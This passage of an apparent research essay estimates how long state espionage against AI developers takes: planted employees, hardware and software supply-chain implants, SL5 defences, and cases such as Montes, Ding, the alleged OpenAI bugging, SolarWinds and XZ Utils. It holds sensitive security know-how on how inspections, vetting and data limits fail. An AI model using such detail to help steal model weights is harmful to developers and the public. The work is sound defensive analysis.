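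Even if some spies are in place on the first day, they may not last through a long pause. People resign, change teams or get caught. If a fifth of a service's remaining sources lose their access each year, only about a third will be left after five years. A service can try to recover a lost position, but it may fail. After Greenglass left the Army in 1946, Soviet intelligence offered to pay for him to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him. Another wartime source, codenamed FOGEL, turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons, to his handlers' regret.

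Because of these losses, the length of the pause still matters. In two weeks a service would lose hardly anyone and have no time to replace them, but over five years it would need replacements and have time to prepare them. Early in a long pause, the service would rely on spies it had placed beforehand, and towards the end it would rely increasingly on new operations.

States also differ in how early they begin spying. A state that has had people inside a developer since 2023 may gain little more from a five-year pause than from a six-month one. One that first notices the developer when the pause makes the news would need most of the extra years to get spies in place.

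## The view that added years help the defender more

The calculations so far hold the developer's security fixed, but a company can rebuild its defences during a pause. The strongest defences take years to build, perhaps as long as a slow spying operation takes to produce results, so a pause of a few weeks is too short for them to help. A five-year pause leaves time to make the developer a much harder target. It may also make tight security easier to accept, because the main drawback for an AI company is slower work, which matters less once the company has stopped racing.

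### How long it takes to reach SL5

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, roughly where the leading companies are now, and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires that the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Everyone who gets near the weights is supervised, and the hardware comes from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier. In 2024, RAND estimated that the hardest of these measures would take around five years, but that a company could take more basic steps, such as cutting the number of people with access, within about a year.

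Later authors hope to reach SL5 sooner. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that her group, the SL5 Task Force, wanted to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a two-to-three-year national programme led by the White House. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the task force's first draft requirements. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029 a company should be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding that it needs it.

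All of these dates are targets, since nobody has built an SL5 facility. They also come from a small circle of people, because both Nevo and the task force build on the RAND study.

The reasons for the delay are fairly concrete, though. Chip designers must build security features into a chip before manufacturing begins, so a company has to ask for them years ahead. Secure buildings need specialised construction and official approval, and a system for vetting staff takes time to set up. Security standards for AI data centres are also unfinished. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, urged Western governments to develop one. By August 2026 the US standards agency NIST had released only an initial draft of its recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

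How much protection SL5 would give is also uncertain. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Other people, such as the commenter jbash, thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Greenblatt's two-year standard

Ryan Greenblatt's standard requires an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort fails over two years, which Greenblatt treats as roughly equivalent to SL5.

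The standard is less reassuring for a longer pause. If the monthly risk stayed constant, a developer that only just met the standard would have a 23 to 43% chance of losing its weights over five years. To keep the five-year risk at 10 to 20%, it would have to cut the monthly risk by 60%. Greenblatt also expected that developers might soon need stronger security, because a state might make an unprecedented effort to steal the weights.

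### Why a pause could make strong security cheaper

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company suffers only part of the harm that a theft would cause, and it falls behind if it invests heavily while its rivals do not. A pause does nothing about the first problem but may ease the second.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July 2026 (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al.), gives the best account of what a company would have to give up to protect its algorithmic secrets. It defines five security levels for these secrets, parallel to the five for model weights. The two lowest impose little burden, and the third begins to restrict how people work. At the fourth, employees accept strict rules on foreign travel, report their relationships and go through a check when they leave a secure room. The fifth bans remote work on the protected secrets and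 may require staff to live on site. It also bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive areas, which is awkward because researchers often combine ideas from several.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed about these costs, and those who stressed them did not generally deny the need for strong security. They disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular organisation. A pause changes that calculation, since a month's delay matters less when nobody is trying to release the next model first.

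How much the added years help the defender depends on the kind of pause. A company that pauses alone will want to avoid security rules that would slow it down after the restart. A coordinated pause relieves more of that pressure, and it may also require some of the same equipment as security does, because the parties need to check on each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes limiting the connections between groups of chips and the outside, so that the chips can run a model but cannot join a large training run. This limit would also make it slower to copy weights out.

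If a coordinated pause is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe, however, security rules that slow research will also slow safety work. Someone also has to pay for the security. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and expects the government to own them.

### Defences against each slow method

The simplest defence against planted employees and cultivated sources is to let fewer people reach the weights and to require two of them to approve anything sensitive. In Nevo's example of 50 people who each have a 2% chance of being a leaker, cutting the group to ten lowers the chance of at least one leaker from 64% to 18%. If every copy needs two people's approval, a theft needs two leakers, and the chance of at least two is 26% among 50 people but under 2% among ten.

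These figures are based on the assumption that leakers act independently and that an honest colleague always notices what the other person is doing. An intelligence service could try to recruit both people in a pair, and a busy colleague might approve a request without reading it. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether a company could manage with so few people. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

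Separating knowledge works best for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it the main structural defence against planted employees, because a spy who gets hired still learns about only one area. Weights are a single set of files, so a company cannot divide them among teams in the same way. It can instead encrypt them and split the key so that no single person can unlock them.

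Renewed vetting addresses the slow part of both methods, in which a planted employee moves towards more sensitive work or a source gradually becomes compromised. The draft SL5 standard requires repeat checks every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. It also requires a new check whenever someone moves to a role with greater access, as a planted employee needs to do. People in sensitive jobs must report foreign contacts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add compulsory holidays and job rotation, since irregularities may surface when the usual person is away.

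Private companies have limited ability to investigate people, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that company vetting may be too weak for SL5 without government help. In her talk, Thiergart called American security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreigners. Slow clearances would be less of an obstacle during a pause of several years.

The main defence against implants is to check hardware before accepting a delivery, by inspecting components, looking for counterfeits and testing a sample of AI chips. Sampling can find a fault that affects a whole batch but is likely to miss a single altered part. If a company tests one chip in twenty, one altered chip has a 95% chance of getting through. The draft standard therefore also relies on different suppliers. Data travelling between sites, for example, passes through two encryption devices from separate makers, so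 tampering with one does not expose the data. Replacing machines frequently also helps, because it removes any implants in them.

Protected hardware for the weights would work against all three slow methods. RAND proposed a device that runs the model but never releases the weights, so even someone with every permission could not copy them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep data secret while the chip works on it, came fourth, and a device like the one RAND proposed came eighth. (Several of the paper's contributors have a stake in companies that sell AI security.) Both technologies remain unfinished. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of today's commercial AI chips do not design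 these protections to withstand a physical attack.

A cruder measure is to limit how much data can leave the building. Suppose a model fills two terabytes and a thief can smuggle out two gigabytes a day within the limit. Copying the whole model would take 1,000 days, so the thief would have less than a fifth of it after six months but all of it before the end of a three-year pause. A limit that is adequate for a short pause may therefore be too loose for a long one, especially since the model doesn't change during the pause. However, the slower pace gives the company almost three years to notice the theft.

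### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have done

Developers already use early versions of several of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data to protect its model weights. It reported more than 100 security controls in all, but aimed them mainly at non-state attackers.

Much of the recent security work concerns offices and staff. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices and separated its private meeting rooms from the public ones. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

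These steps make it harder to overhear a conversation or enter a room without permission, so they probably protect algorithmic secrets more than weights. They still fall well short of SL5. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but their involvement does not commit either company to following it.

### Offline, internal or public use

How much a pause helps the defender also depends on what happens to the model in the meantime. The safest choice is to encrypt the weights, store them offline and run nothing. A few custodians could then look after them, and an implant in the data centre would have nothing to intercept. A thief would need both the stored copy and the means to decrypt it. But storing the weights this way suits a complete halt better than a pause meant for studying the model.

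Even a company that uses the model only for its own safety research must give some access to researchers and the engineers who run the machines. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard mainly for models used internally. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small sealed networks that each fit inside one building. Researchers cannot run code interactively in an enclave. They must first get each program tested and approved, although they can run many experiments outside on the wider closed network. This is a serious inconvenience for researchers studying how a model works internally, because they need direct access to the weights.

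Serving the model to customers exposes it most, because the company needs more machines, probably at several sites, and more people to maintain them. Customers can also train an imitation on the model's answers, though they do not receive the weights. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. Thiergart considered it an open question whether a company could serve a model at SL5 at all. Plan A is close to serving customers in this way, since it keeps its models in use.

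A paused developer does have one advantage in all three conditions: it doesn't need to train anything bigger. The draft standard allows large transfers between enclaves only on encrypted drives carried by hand, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. This restriction matters little if the company is only running a finished model. Nevo proposes starting with small secure sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. Nevo also suggests using these sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be too important to leave elsewhere, which would suit a model held back during a pause.

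### Spies and implants already inside

New defences may leave an existing spy in place. If a company picked ten custodians at random from the 50 people who had access, a lone spy among them would have a one-in-five chance of being chosen. The real chance may be higher, because companies look for experience and a clean record, and a planted employee who has done good work for six years may have both. Vetting staff again gives the company another chance to find the spy, but it may only repeat checks that the spy has already passed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that planted employees remain difficult to detect, and they consider government-style clearances an imperfect remedy.

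Implants are easier to leave behind, because the company can move the weights to new machines. But someone has to make and install those machines. Building a secure site also brings in construction workers, guards, equipment suppliers and new security staff while the company is changing its routines. If the company replaces outside software with its own, it needs more programmers, and the new programs will have had less testing than the ones they replace. An intelligence service that never got into the old data centre may find it easier to get into the new one during construction.

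In a coordinated pause, the other side may also send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe foreign officials visiting data centres to count chips and set up cameras. The host can escort them and keep them away from the weights, but refusing them entry would undermine the agreement.

Added time does increase the chance of catching a spy before the theft. If a company has a 2% chance each month of exposing an operation, it would catch 38% of operations that last two years. If better monitoring raised the monthly chance to 5%, it would catch 71%. Under the draft standard, a spy who waits two years would go through only one scheduled round of vetting, while one who waits five years would go through three or four, plus another for each move to a more sensitive role.

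Assuming a steady monthly chance of detection, however, is probably too generous to the defender. A planted employee who is waiting for a promotion spends most days doing the job honestly, which leaves little to detect. The employee is most likely to be caught when contacting the foreign service or carrying out the theft, and a company that notices only the theft may be too late to stop it.

### The race between building and spying

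Suppose SL5 takes three years to build, a spying operation takes two, and both begin on the first day of a pause. The thief has the weights a year before the defences are ready. If SL5 instead takes two years and the operation takes three, the company finishes building with a year of the operation left, and SL5 has a chance to stop it.

Since lead times vary, neither side can count on winning. The table uses the same spread of lead times as the earlier examples, in which half the operations finish within the typical time. It assumes that every operation would succeed if nothing stopped it, and that SL5, once in place, stops 80% of the operations still under way.

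| Chance of theft | SL5 takes three years, typical operation takes two | SL5 takes two years, typical operation takes three |
|---|---|---|
| Before SL5 is ready | 79% | 21% |
| Within five years, with SL5 | 83% | 34% |
| Within five years, without SL5 | 97% | 85% |

SL5 cuts the five-year risk by 51 percentage points when the defender is faster, but by 14 when the attacker is faster. Either side can improve its odds by preparing before the pause. A company that had reached the task force's goal, and could switch SL5 on in six months, would lower its five-year risk to about 20% against a typical two-year operation. But if that operation already had a 24-month head start, it would have a 67% chance of finishing before the company was ready.

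If the only question is whether someone steals the model before the pause ends, none of these figures makes a long pause safer than a short one. A theft can't be undone, so an extra month can only add to the total risk, however good the defences become.

It is better to compare a long pause with what the company would otherwise have done in the same years. Suppose the company faces a 2% monthly risk of having its best weights stolen, whether or not it is paused, and that SL5 lowers the risk to 0.44%, which corresponds to the 90% end of Greenblatt's standard. If the company pauses for six months, goes back to racing and never builds SL5, it has a 70% chance of a theft within five years. If it stays paused and finishes SL5 after three years, the chance is 57%, or 47% if SL5 takes only two years. The company that went back to racing would also have newer and more powerful models to lose.

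That advantage depends on the pause speeding up the work. The SL5 Task Force is trying to design defences that companies can prepare while they compete. If it succeeds, a developer could reach SL5 just as soon without a long pause. If competition keeps companies from doing the work, a long pause might be their best opportunity, provided they start building as soon as it begins.

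## How long a planted employee takes to reach secrets

The worked examples so far assume that a typical slow operation takes 24 months. Court records and official accounts of past spies allow a rough check on that figure for planted employees. The lead time has four stages: getting hired, gaining trust, moving to a role with access, and taking the material out.

### What lengthens and shortens each stage

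Getting hired takes longest if the intelligence service has to train someone from scratch, because an AI researcher may need most of a decade of study. The service can skip this by approaching someone who already has the skills and is looking for a job. Leading AI companies still reject most applicants. If each candidate has a 10% chance of an offer, the service needs seven candidates for a slightly better than even chance that at least one gets in. Getting hired is easier when a company is growing rapidly, and a hiring freeze shuts out new applicants.

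How long a planted employee takes to reach secrets depends on the company's access rules. If most engineers can read most of the code, a new employee needs very little trust to start stealing training methods. It takes longer if the company grants access in stages, or requires a manager to vouch for the employee each time access is extended. Time also helps a spy informally, because colleagues are less likely to question someone they have worked with for two years.

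Moving to a role with access is the stage the spy controls least, because someone else usually has to leave first. In the earlier example of 50 people with full access to the weights, ten posts open up each year. Suppose the company fills them all from its own staff and a planted employee has a 5% chance of getting each one. The employee then has about a 2% chance of getting at least one in two weeks, 40% in a year and 92% in five years. If the company leaves half the vacant posts empty, the one-year chance falls to 23% and the five-year chance to 72%. A spy hired directly into the right team skips this stage.

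Removing material takes anywhere from an afternoon for a memorised training method to years for weights under a strict limit on outgoing data. Someone who only wants to learn executives' plans may not need access to any computer system, as prosecutors allege in a recent case at OpenAI.

### The recording device at OpenAI

US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI. He has not stood trial and is presumed innocent.

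Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He had previously worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). According to the FBI evidence described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), he allegedly asked an AI assistant inside OpenAI around mid-August 2026 which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. The evidence also includes security camera footage of him near one executive room on ten different days in September, although he had no authority to use the room.

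Prosecutors say he installed the device behind the room's television on about 28 September, and staff found it two days later. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television, and that day security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He faces a single charge under the Wiretap Act, a law against secretly intercepting communications, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

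Most of the allegations about Alfozan's Saudi ties come from the argument over bail. Prosecutors say he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to come home and work on an AI project. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED, quotes one message from May 2026: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan allegedly answered "100", meaning he agreed. The Saudi consulate offered to help with his bail. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country.

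These contacts may have begun before OpenAI hired him, but they do not show that anyone sent him there. A government that wants to build up its AI industry has ordinary reasons to court an engineer at OpenAI, and it might help a citizen in an American jail no matter what he had done.

On 19 October magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because he might flee, as Al-Monitor reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government.

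Alfozan's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC. The day after the ruling, they asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave the hearing date as 3 December.

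That request contains the most serious allegations so far. Investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, according to a local report, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one meeting involved representatives of a foreign government, and many discussions may have included trade secrets. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

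If the device was the first attempt to take anything, it came 14 or 15 months after OpenAI hired him, and the company noticed within two days. But OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any files on the device, so the recordings presumably came from somewhere else, and some may be older. If so, the taking began earlier and went unnoticed for longer.

The case also shows how a planted employee might reach secrets without waiting for a promotion. After more than a year at OpenAI, Alfozan was still not allowed to enter the room, but a hidden recorder would have captured what executives said there, though not model weights.

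Both 28 and 30 September fall within OpenAI's eleven-day pause, which began on 20 September. Nothing public links the two. The alleged questions about meeting rooms came about a month before the pause started, which is some evidence that it did not prompt the plan. (A photo caption in KQED's report dates the planting to 5 October, after the pause, but this conflicts with the complaint.)

### Linwei Ding at Google

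Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for its AI data centres. According to the US indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. Ding spent several months in China from October 2022 and helped the company look for investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own AI company in Shanghai. He remained a Google employee the whole time, and at one point a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be there while he was in China.

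Google became suspicious in December 2023, when it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files from China. He said he had wanted only a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its old network records and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

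This history doesn't show that Ding was planted. The earliest outside offer in the indictment came after he started copying, and a wish to found his own company would explain most of what he did. The verdict doesn't show that he was planted either. Under US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that a foreign government will benefit, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the government gave any orders.

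Ding's first known theft came roughly three years after he was hired. His job involved the systems he stole information about, so he may have been able to copy useful files long before he decided to do it. A planted employee in the same job would have intended to steal from the first day and could have done so much sooner.

### Ana Montes and the Russian illegals

Ana Montes is a clear example of a planted employee. In 1984 she had a clerical job at the US Justice Department and was studying for a master's degree in Washington, where she openly criticised American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence heard about her through a fellow student and recruited her. She then applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign armed forces for the US military, and started there in September 1985, about nine months after the student had introduced her to a Cuban intelligence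 officer.

She needed few of the usual intermediate steps because the DIA hired her as an analyst, a job that involved reading secret documents. She later became its leading specialist on Cuba. According to the FBI, she memorised what she read and typed it up at home rather than carrying documents out of the building. The information she gave Cuba included the identities of four American undercover officers.

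The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, 16 years after she joined. A colleague had reported suspicions about her in 1996, but she got through an interview with a DIA security official and kept her job. The official remembered her four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban spy. Her spying started quickly and took many years to detect, even though she worked for an intelligence agency that vetted its staff.

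Russia's "illegals" had much more time but achieved much less, as far as is publicly known. Illegals are intelligence officers who live abroad with no visible connection to their government, often under invented identities. In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people working for Russian intelligence in the United States. Some had been in the country since the 1990s. They had bought houses, raised children and taken ordinary jobs, while Moscow expected them to befriend people close to American policymakers.

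The ten pleaded guilty to acting as unregistered foreign agents, and the United States exchanged them for four prisoners held in Russia. According to the FBI, they never obtained any classified documents. Their failure does not show that slow placement is useless, because the FBI had watched several of them for about a decade and could have stepped in if they had come near anything important. They also had false identities, which a background check for secret work might have exposed. They relied on contacts, a less direct route to secrets than working for the organisation that holds them. Montes used her real name and qualifications, as a planted employee at an AI company probably would.

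### North Korean remote workers

North Korea has shown how quickly an outsider can get hired by a company. It sends out thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. Most want the salary, which helps fund the government, but some also steal data.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff in computer security, described such a case in July 2024. A new software engineer had used a stolen American identity to pass its background check and several video interviews. As soon as his company laptop reached him, someone loaded malicious software onto it. KnowBe4's security team noticed that evening and cut the laptop off within about half an hour, before the company lost any data.

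The security firm Secureworks reported in October 2024 that a North Korean contractor copied a company's private data almost immediately after starting work. The company dismissed him some months later for poor performance and then received a ransom demand.

These workers are fast because they don't need to be promoted or stay long. They apply for many jobs at once and can lose most of them and still succeed. That approach suits someone who will take whatever data a new remote worker can see, but a leading AI developer is unlikely to give such a person access to its best model. Anthropic's warning about applicants with false identities may partly concern these workers.

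### The cases compared

The table shows how long after being hired each employee is first known to have taken anything, and how long it then took someone to notice. The entries for Alfozan are allegations.

| Case | Hiring to first known taking | First taking to detection | What was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | 14 to 15 months, or less | Two days for the device, perhaps longer for other recordings | Allegedly, dozens of recordings and some confidential files |
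| Ding, Google | About three years | About 19 months | Trade secrets about AI chips and supercomputers |
| Montes, DIA | Soon after hiring, though the exact date is not public | About 16 years | Military and intelligence secrets |
| Russian illegals | No known taking of secrets, after more than ten years in some cases | Not applicable, since the FBI watched several for about a decade | No classified documents |
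| North Korean worker, KnowBe4 | No successful taking, but an attempt on the first day | About half an hour | Nothing |
| North Korean contractor, Secureworks case | Almost immediate | Some months | Private company data |

The time a planted employee takes to reach secrets ranges from a day to more than ten years. Much of the difference comes from how far the person's first job was from the material. Montes and Ding worked with secrets as part of their duties, as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did at Los Alamos. Alfozan allegedly had to go outside his duties to reach them, and the illegals had no jobs inside the organisations whose secrets Moscow wanted.

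The table also leaves out spies who haven't been caught, which distorts the times in more than one direction. It makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose many spies began stealing four years ago and each has a 1% chance of being caught every month. About 38% of them would have been caught by now, after an average of 22 months. The average for the whole group, including those still at work, would eventually be about 100 months, so the solved cases alone would make detection look more than four times as fast as it is.

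The effect on the time before the first theft is harder to judge. A careful spy who waits for years and then takes one important thing is less likely to appear in court records than an impatient one who copies files for months. Planted employees who never reach anything useful and quietly resign are missing too. Both gaps make spies look faster than they are. But investigators know only the first theft they can prove, and if there was an earlier one, the spy was faster than the record suggests.

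Another weakness is that the table contains few people whom a foreign service demonstrably placed inside a target to steal its secrets. Montes is the only one whose employer held secrets as important as a leading AI model, and she joined it more than 40 years ago. None of the cases involves the theft of model weights.

### Pauses of weeks, one year and five years

The vacancy example and Montes's nine months can be combined to estimate the total lead time. Suppose a service needs nine months to find a suitable person and get them hired. The new employee then has a 5% chance of getting each of the ten posts that open every year, and can copy the material soon after getting one. Half of all such operations would succeed within about 25 months, which is close to the 24 months in the earlier examples. The match depends heavily on the numbers chosen, but the calculation shows that two years is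 a reasonable figure for this method, even if the service is not unusually slow or clumsy.

The next table gives the chance that the spy reaches the weights before the pause ends, assuming the service gets the spy hired and nobody catches the spy first.

| Length of pause | Service starts when the pause begins | Spy already on the staff, but without access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0% | 2% |
| 12 months | 12% | 40% |
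| 60 months | 89% | 92% |

A pause of a few weeks would normally end before an intelligence service could get anyone hired, and a remote worker hired that quickly would be very unlikely to reach a guarded model. The danger in so short a time comes from people who already have access or find a way to work without it. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, an employee can hide a recorder and wait for executives to talk, all within days.

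A one-year pause is long enough to plant a new employee and have them reach secrets only if most things go well. Montes would have had about three months left after joining the DIA, which may have been enough because her first job gave her access to secrets. An employee who took nothing for the first 14 or 15 months after being hired would have run out of time, as would one who waited as long as Ding. A year is a substantial opportunity for someone hired before the pause.

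A five-year pause is long enough for nearly all of these timetables. Even a spy who took nine months to get hired and then waited three years, as Ding did, whatever his reason, would have more than a year to spare. In a pause that long, it matters little whether the service started beforehand or on the first day. The illegals are the exception, and they show that a service can spend more than ten years on people who never reach anything secret.

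The company's hiring could change these results considerably. If it hired no one during the pause, a service with no one inside would have to use another method. If it kept hiring but filled only half the posts with access to secrets, the chance that a service starting from nothing would reach them would fall from 12% to 6% over one year, and from 89% to 66% over five.

Slow detection is also a problem even in a short pause. If a thief copied a model on the first day of a one-year pause and the developer took as long to notice as Google did with Ding, the developer would discover the theft about seven months after the pause ended. When it decided to restart, it would have believed that nobody else had the model.

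## How long hardware and supply-chain implants take to pay off

An intelligence service that cannot get an agent hired at an AI developer may be able to tamper with something the company buys instead. This also avoids the risk that an agent will confess.

### Why implants are slow

Implants are slow to produce intelligence because the intelligence service controls only part of the process. It has to compromise a product or its supplier. The target then has to buy the product, install it and use it for something secret. After that, the information has to get out without anyone noticing. If a company buys new servers every 18 months, a service that has an altered part ready on a random day will wait nine months on average for the next order, and that order may go to another supplier.

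An intelligence service can alter equipment at the factory, which may spread the implant to thousands of customers but gives the service little control over which customers receive it. It can also intercept a particular shipment on its way to the customer, which is more precise but requires knowing about the shipment and getting hold of it. American agencies favour interception, according to leaked documents described in a 2018 Bloomberg article (quoted in Firmware Security's *Bloomberg*, 2018).

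Software offers two more routes. An intelligence service can break into a software company and tamper with an update that customers then install. Or an agent can join a software project as a helpful outsider, earn the trust of its maintainers and later add hidden code. The second route takes longer but requires no break-in.

### Bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad

The Soviet bugging of typewriters used by US diplomats is a well-documented case of interception in transit. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how Soviet intelligence hid bugs in 16 IBM electric typewriters, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs detected what was typed and sent it by radio to a nearby listening post. Soviet officers probably installed them while customs held the typewriters. The NSA found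 no sign that any American had helped.

The first bugged typewriter went to the US embassy in Moscow in October 1976. More arrived in 1977, 1982 and January 1984, and the design went through five versions. In August 1983 the NSA learned that another country had found a Soviet bug in its embassy. President Reagan approved a plan to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment in February 1984, and on 23 July a technician found the first bug while X-raying a typewriter. By then the operation had lasted almost eight years. The Americans had taken nearly a year after the warning to find a bug, and four more bugged typewriters had arrived in that time.

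An earlier inspection, in 1978, had missed the bugs. A technician examined the embassy's typewriters but X-rayed only the parts that supplied power. He expected any change to be there, but the bugs of that period ran on their own batteries. The Soviets could also switch the bugs off remotely when inspectors were nearby.

Nobody could measure how much the Soviet Union learned. The State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years, so the FBI could not work out where each typewriter had stood or who had used it.

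Maneki does not say how long the Soviets spent developing the first bug, so the full lead time is unknown. Later bugs must have taken much less time, since NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour. The Soviets were also spying in their own capital, where their officials handled the cargo. A state spying on an American data centre does not control American customs, but it may control the factory or port the goods leave from.

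### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

As early as January 2019, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the intruders began with test code. In February 2020 they started adding malicious code to a file in Orion's updates. Customers could download the tainted updates from late March to early June, and the code lay dormant for about two weeks after installation. The operation could therefore have yielded its first information around mid-April 2020, some 15 months after the break-in.

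A security firm found evidence of the SolarWinds campaign in November 2020 and announced it in December. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update, but SolarWinds estimated that the intruders then compromised fewer than 100. The victims included nine US federal agencies.

The Russians reached thousands of organisations through one supplier and then chose the ones worth spying on. A state with access on that scale would have a head start in spying on any AI developer among the infected customers, even if it had not set out to target one.

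The XZ Utils backdoor took longer to prepare. XZ Utils is free data-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system, and an unpaid volunteer ran the project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) reconstructs the events. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a harmless improvement, the first of many. From April 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. A version with a hidden backdoor came out on 24 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution.

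The backdoor lasted about five weeks, until the software engineer Andres Freund discovered it and published a warning on 29 March. It had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test versions, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported soon afterwards that apparently nobody had been able to exploit it.

Before Freund discovered the backdoor, developers of another part of Linux were already removing the link it depended on, and they approved that change on 5 March. This routine cleanup, by people who knew nothing about the backdoor, could have wasted more than two years of preparation. Cox's timeline does not identify who was behind Jia Tan, so the case shows how long this method can take but not that a state used it.

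### Pagers and walkie-talkies from a front company

In September 2024, thousands of pagers and walkie-talkies belonging to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed armed group in Lebanon, exploded over two days. About 30 people died, including two children, and around 3,000 were injured. Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the preparations in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Both had helped lead the operation, so their account may be too favorable.

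Mossad began work on the walkie-talkies more than ten years before the September 2024 attack on Hezbollah. It put explosives in the batteries and used shell companies to sell Hezbollah more than 16,000 of the devices. Fighters were meant to wear them only in battle, so in 2022 Mossad began developing a pager that people would carry all the time. It had learned that Hezbollah bought pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, so it used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to reach a licensing deal with Gold Apollo and made the pagers itself. It also hired the saleswoman Hezbollah usually dealt with, who did not know she was working for Mossad. By the time of the attack, Hezbollah members were carrying about 5,000 of the pagers.

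The pagers therefore took 20 to 33 months, depending on when in 2022 the work began. The walkie-talkies are a poor guide to lead times because they lay unused for about ten years, apparently by choice.

Neither device could collect information. Both show that a state can set up a convincing supplier and sell to a cautious customer for years. But a bomb only has to receive a signal, while a spying device also has to send information back, which gives the target more chances to notice it.

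### The cases compared with the length of a pause

| Case | Preparation before the first possible result | What happened next | Result |
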